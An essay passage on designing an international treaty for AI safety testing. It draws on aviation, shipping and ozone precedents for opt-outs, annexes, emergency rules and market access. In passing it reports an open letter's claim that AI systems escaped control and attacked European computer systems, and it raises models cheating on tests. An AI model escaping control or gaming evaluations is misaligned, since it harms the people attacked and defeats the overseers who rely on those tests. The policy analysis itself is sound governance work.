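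A single refusal would also do more damage than in aviation. If one country licenses pilots badly, other countries can keep those pilots out of their airspace, but harm from AI can cross borders without anyone's permission. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, describes incidents in which AI systems escaped control and attacked European computer systems. The ozone treaty, whose limits bind every party, responded to a similar problem, since a chemical released in one country damages the ozone layer above all of them.

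This objection is decisive for some rules and weak for others. If a rule aims to prevent anyone from building a certain kind of system, one country outside the agreement can defeat it. Testing rules are useful even if only some developers follow them. When a developer tests a model before release, somebody has at least looked for its dangers, and a model tested in Britain is no less safe because another developer skipped its tests. An opt-out procedure that lets individual countries exit therefore suits testing rules much better than bans.

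### Standards that nobody can yet check

Engineers mostly agree on how to tell whether an aircraft has the equipment an ICAO rule requires, but tests of AI are less settled. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) acknowledges that a model's score can change with the software around it and with how much computing it may use on each question. The paper proposes a common way to detect when AI has begun to speed up AI research, a danger sign in several companies' safety policies, by watching whether overall progress accelerates. But a sudden increase in computing power could also cause the acceleration, so two governments could look at the same data and honestly disagree about whether a company had crossed the threshold.

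Few authorities could check the results either. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents. In the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and none outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the bodies that test models had the power to act on what they found.

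The health regulations support this objection, because for years they legally required governments to have laboratories and trained staff that many did not have. A binding test standard could end up the same way. An inspector can check from records whether a developer ran the listed tests on the model it released and reported all the results, so the standard should start there. It would not have to settle the scientific question of whether the model is safe. Port inspectors work on a similar principle when they check a ship's certificates and equipment without trying to predict whether it will sink.

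### Consent to tests that governments cannot read

Some of the tests would have to be secret, because a detailed set of questions about making a pathogen more dangerous would help someone trying to do so. Western governments kept quiet about Novichok nerve agents partly for this reason.

Secret test questions are a particular problem for an opt-out procedure, because silence counts as consent only if governments have been able to read what they are accepting. The agency could publish which abilities the tests must measure, how reliable the tests must be and what result triggers a report, while a few authorised laboratories kept the questions secret. Governments would then accept or refuse the published criteria. They would still have to trust the laboratories, including another country's if they had none of their own.

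Companies also have secrets, and private firms hold most of the information about what models can do. Researchers at the think tank Chatham House, cited by Schwab and colleagues, regard this as one of the structural obstacles to global coordination. According to the open letter to EU leaders, even under the AI Act the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to check developers' compute use and test results. A treaty that required only self-declarations would have the same weakness as the health regulations.

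### Duties in the treaty, numbers in annexes

Experience in aviation and shipping suggests keeping the basic duties in the treaty and the details in annexes. For the invented standard, the treaty would require developers of the most capable models to test them for dangerous abilities before release. An annex would define which models are covered and which abilities count as dangerous. The test questions could go into a manual that the agency can change immediately, like ICAO's Technical Instructions on dangerous goods. If a test stopped being useful, developers would still have a duty to test, just as the ban on chemical weapons covers agents not on its list.

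The annex could also contain a schedule that lowered the threshold by two-thirds each year unless the agency decided otherwise, so the agency would not need to vote on each reduction. That rate would match the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress, and the threshold would keep falling even if the agency was slow to act, which would help keep the rule current. Governments accepted steps of this kind in advance when they agreed to phase out HCFCs. The schedule would sometimes be wrong, and companies would push to suspend it as more of their models came under the rule.

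The annex would need clear limits. An agency that turned a duty to test into a power to stop a release would face the same argument about scope that the IMO faced over its climate charge. Negotiators could avoid some of these arguments by listing in the treaty what an annex may never do.

### Emergency rules that expire

An AI agency would sometimes need to act within days, for example if a widely used test turned out to be easy for models to cheat. ICAO's power bank rules are a precedent for acting quickly, and the draft by Scher and colleagues adds an expiry date. An expiry date makes the power to issue such rules easier to accept, because governments that had no chance to refuse a rule know it will end.

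The airliner-tracking rule took about eleven months to adopt and four more to become law. If an emergency rule lapsed after six months and its permanent replacement took as long as the airliner-tracking rule, there would be no rule for about nine months. To prevent this gap, the emergency rule would need to last about fifteen months, or the agency would have to be able to renew it. Unlimited renewals would let the agency avoid the refusal stage altogether, so allowing one renewal, by a larger majority than the first vote, might be a reasonable compromise.

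### Reasons for refusing

Most governments that rejected the 2024 health amendments did so because they lacked time, but their rejections had the same legal effect as objections to the content. An opt-out procedure for AI standards could require a government that refuses one to state its reasons, as the reformed northwest Atlantic fishing treaty does, and to say what it will do instead. The procedure could give a fixed extension to a government that needs a vote in parliament. A government that distrusts the agency's tests could agree to run its own and share the results, which would preserve much of the standard's benefit.

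A panel could review a government's reasons for refusing a standard within about three months, as one did in the dispute over Russia's jack mackerel quota. That panel could look at catch records, but a government that cited national security in refusing an AI standard would probably not let outsiders examine the evidence. The duty to give reasons would therefore work best against careless refusals and do little to stop a determined government.

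### Access to markets

Restrictions at ports and airports discourage noncompliance with shipping and aviation rules. The EU has the closest equivalent for AI. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. If the EU and other large markets accepted only models that had undergone the standard's tests, American companies would have a reason to run those tests even if their government had refused the standard.

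Researchers disagree about how far this would reach, and Schwab and colleagues set out both sides. One view is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for Europe, so European rules would change little elsewhere. The other is that safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate version for each market costs too much, so the strictest large market sets the standard for all. The second view seems stronger for tests before release, because a developer that tests a model for Europe has also tested the model it sells elsewhere.

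A ship has to call at ports to earn money, but a developer can use a model internally or release it only in its home country. Restricting market access would give other governments no control over such models, which may include the most dangerous ones. Governments that restricted access would also have to withstand retaliation of the kind the United States threatened over shipping's climate rules. Schwab and colleagues quote the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers EU enforcement against leading developers politically fragile.

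### A core without exits

Negotiators could make a few duties binding on every party, as the ozone treaty does, and let parties refuse the rest. The best candidates for binding duties are those that are easy to comply with and lose most of their value if one party stays out. These include reporting serious incidents within a few days and letting inspectors confirm that a developer ran the required tests, though inspections would meet more resistance. The agency could then change the details of these duties by a vote binding on every government, provided that the majority had to include the states with the leading developers.

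A state could still leave the treaty. In 2002, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a Cold War agreement with the Soviet Union on missile defences. Finke argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of their sovereignty, but would omit the right to withdraw if no country outside the agreement could catch up. A core that states cannot leave is therefore more realistic once every state with a leading developer has joined.

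The notice period for leaving would also have to fit the timetable for new rules. Finke's four-month period is shorter than most in a sample of 86 international agreements. With that much notice, a government that lost a vote could wait a full year on the MARPOL timetable, see how its companies were doing and still leave before the rule took effect, but on the aviation timetable it would have to decide almost at once.
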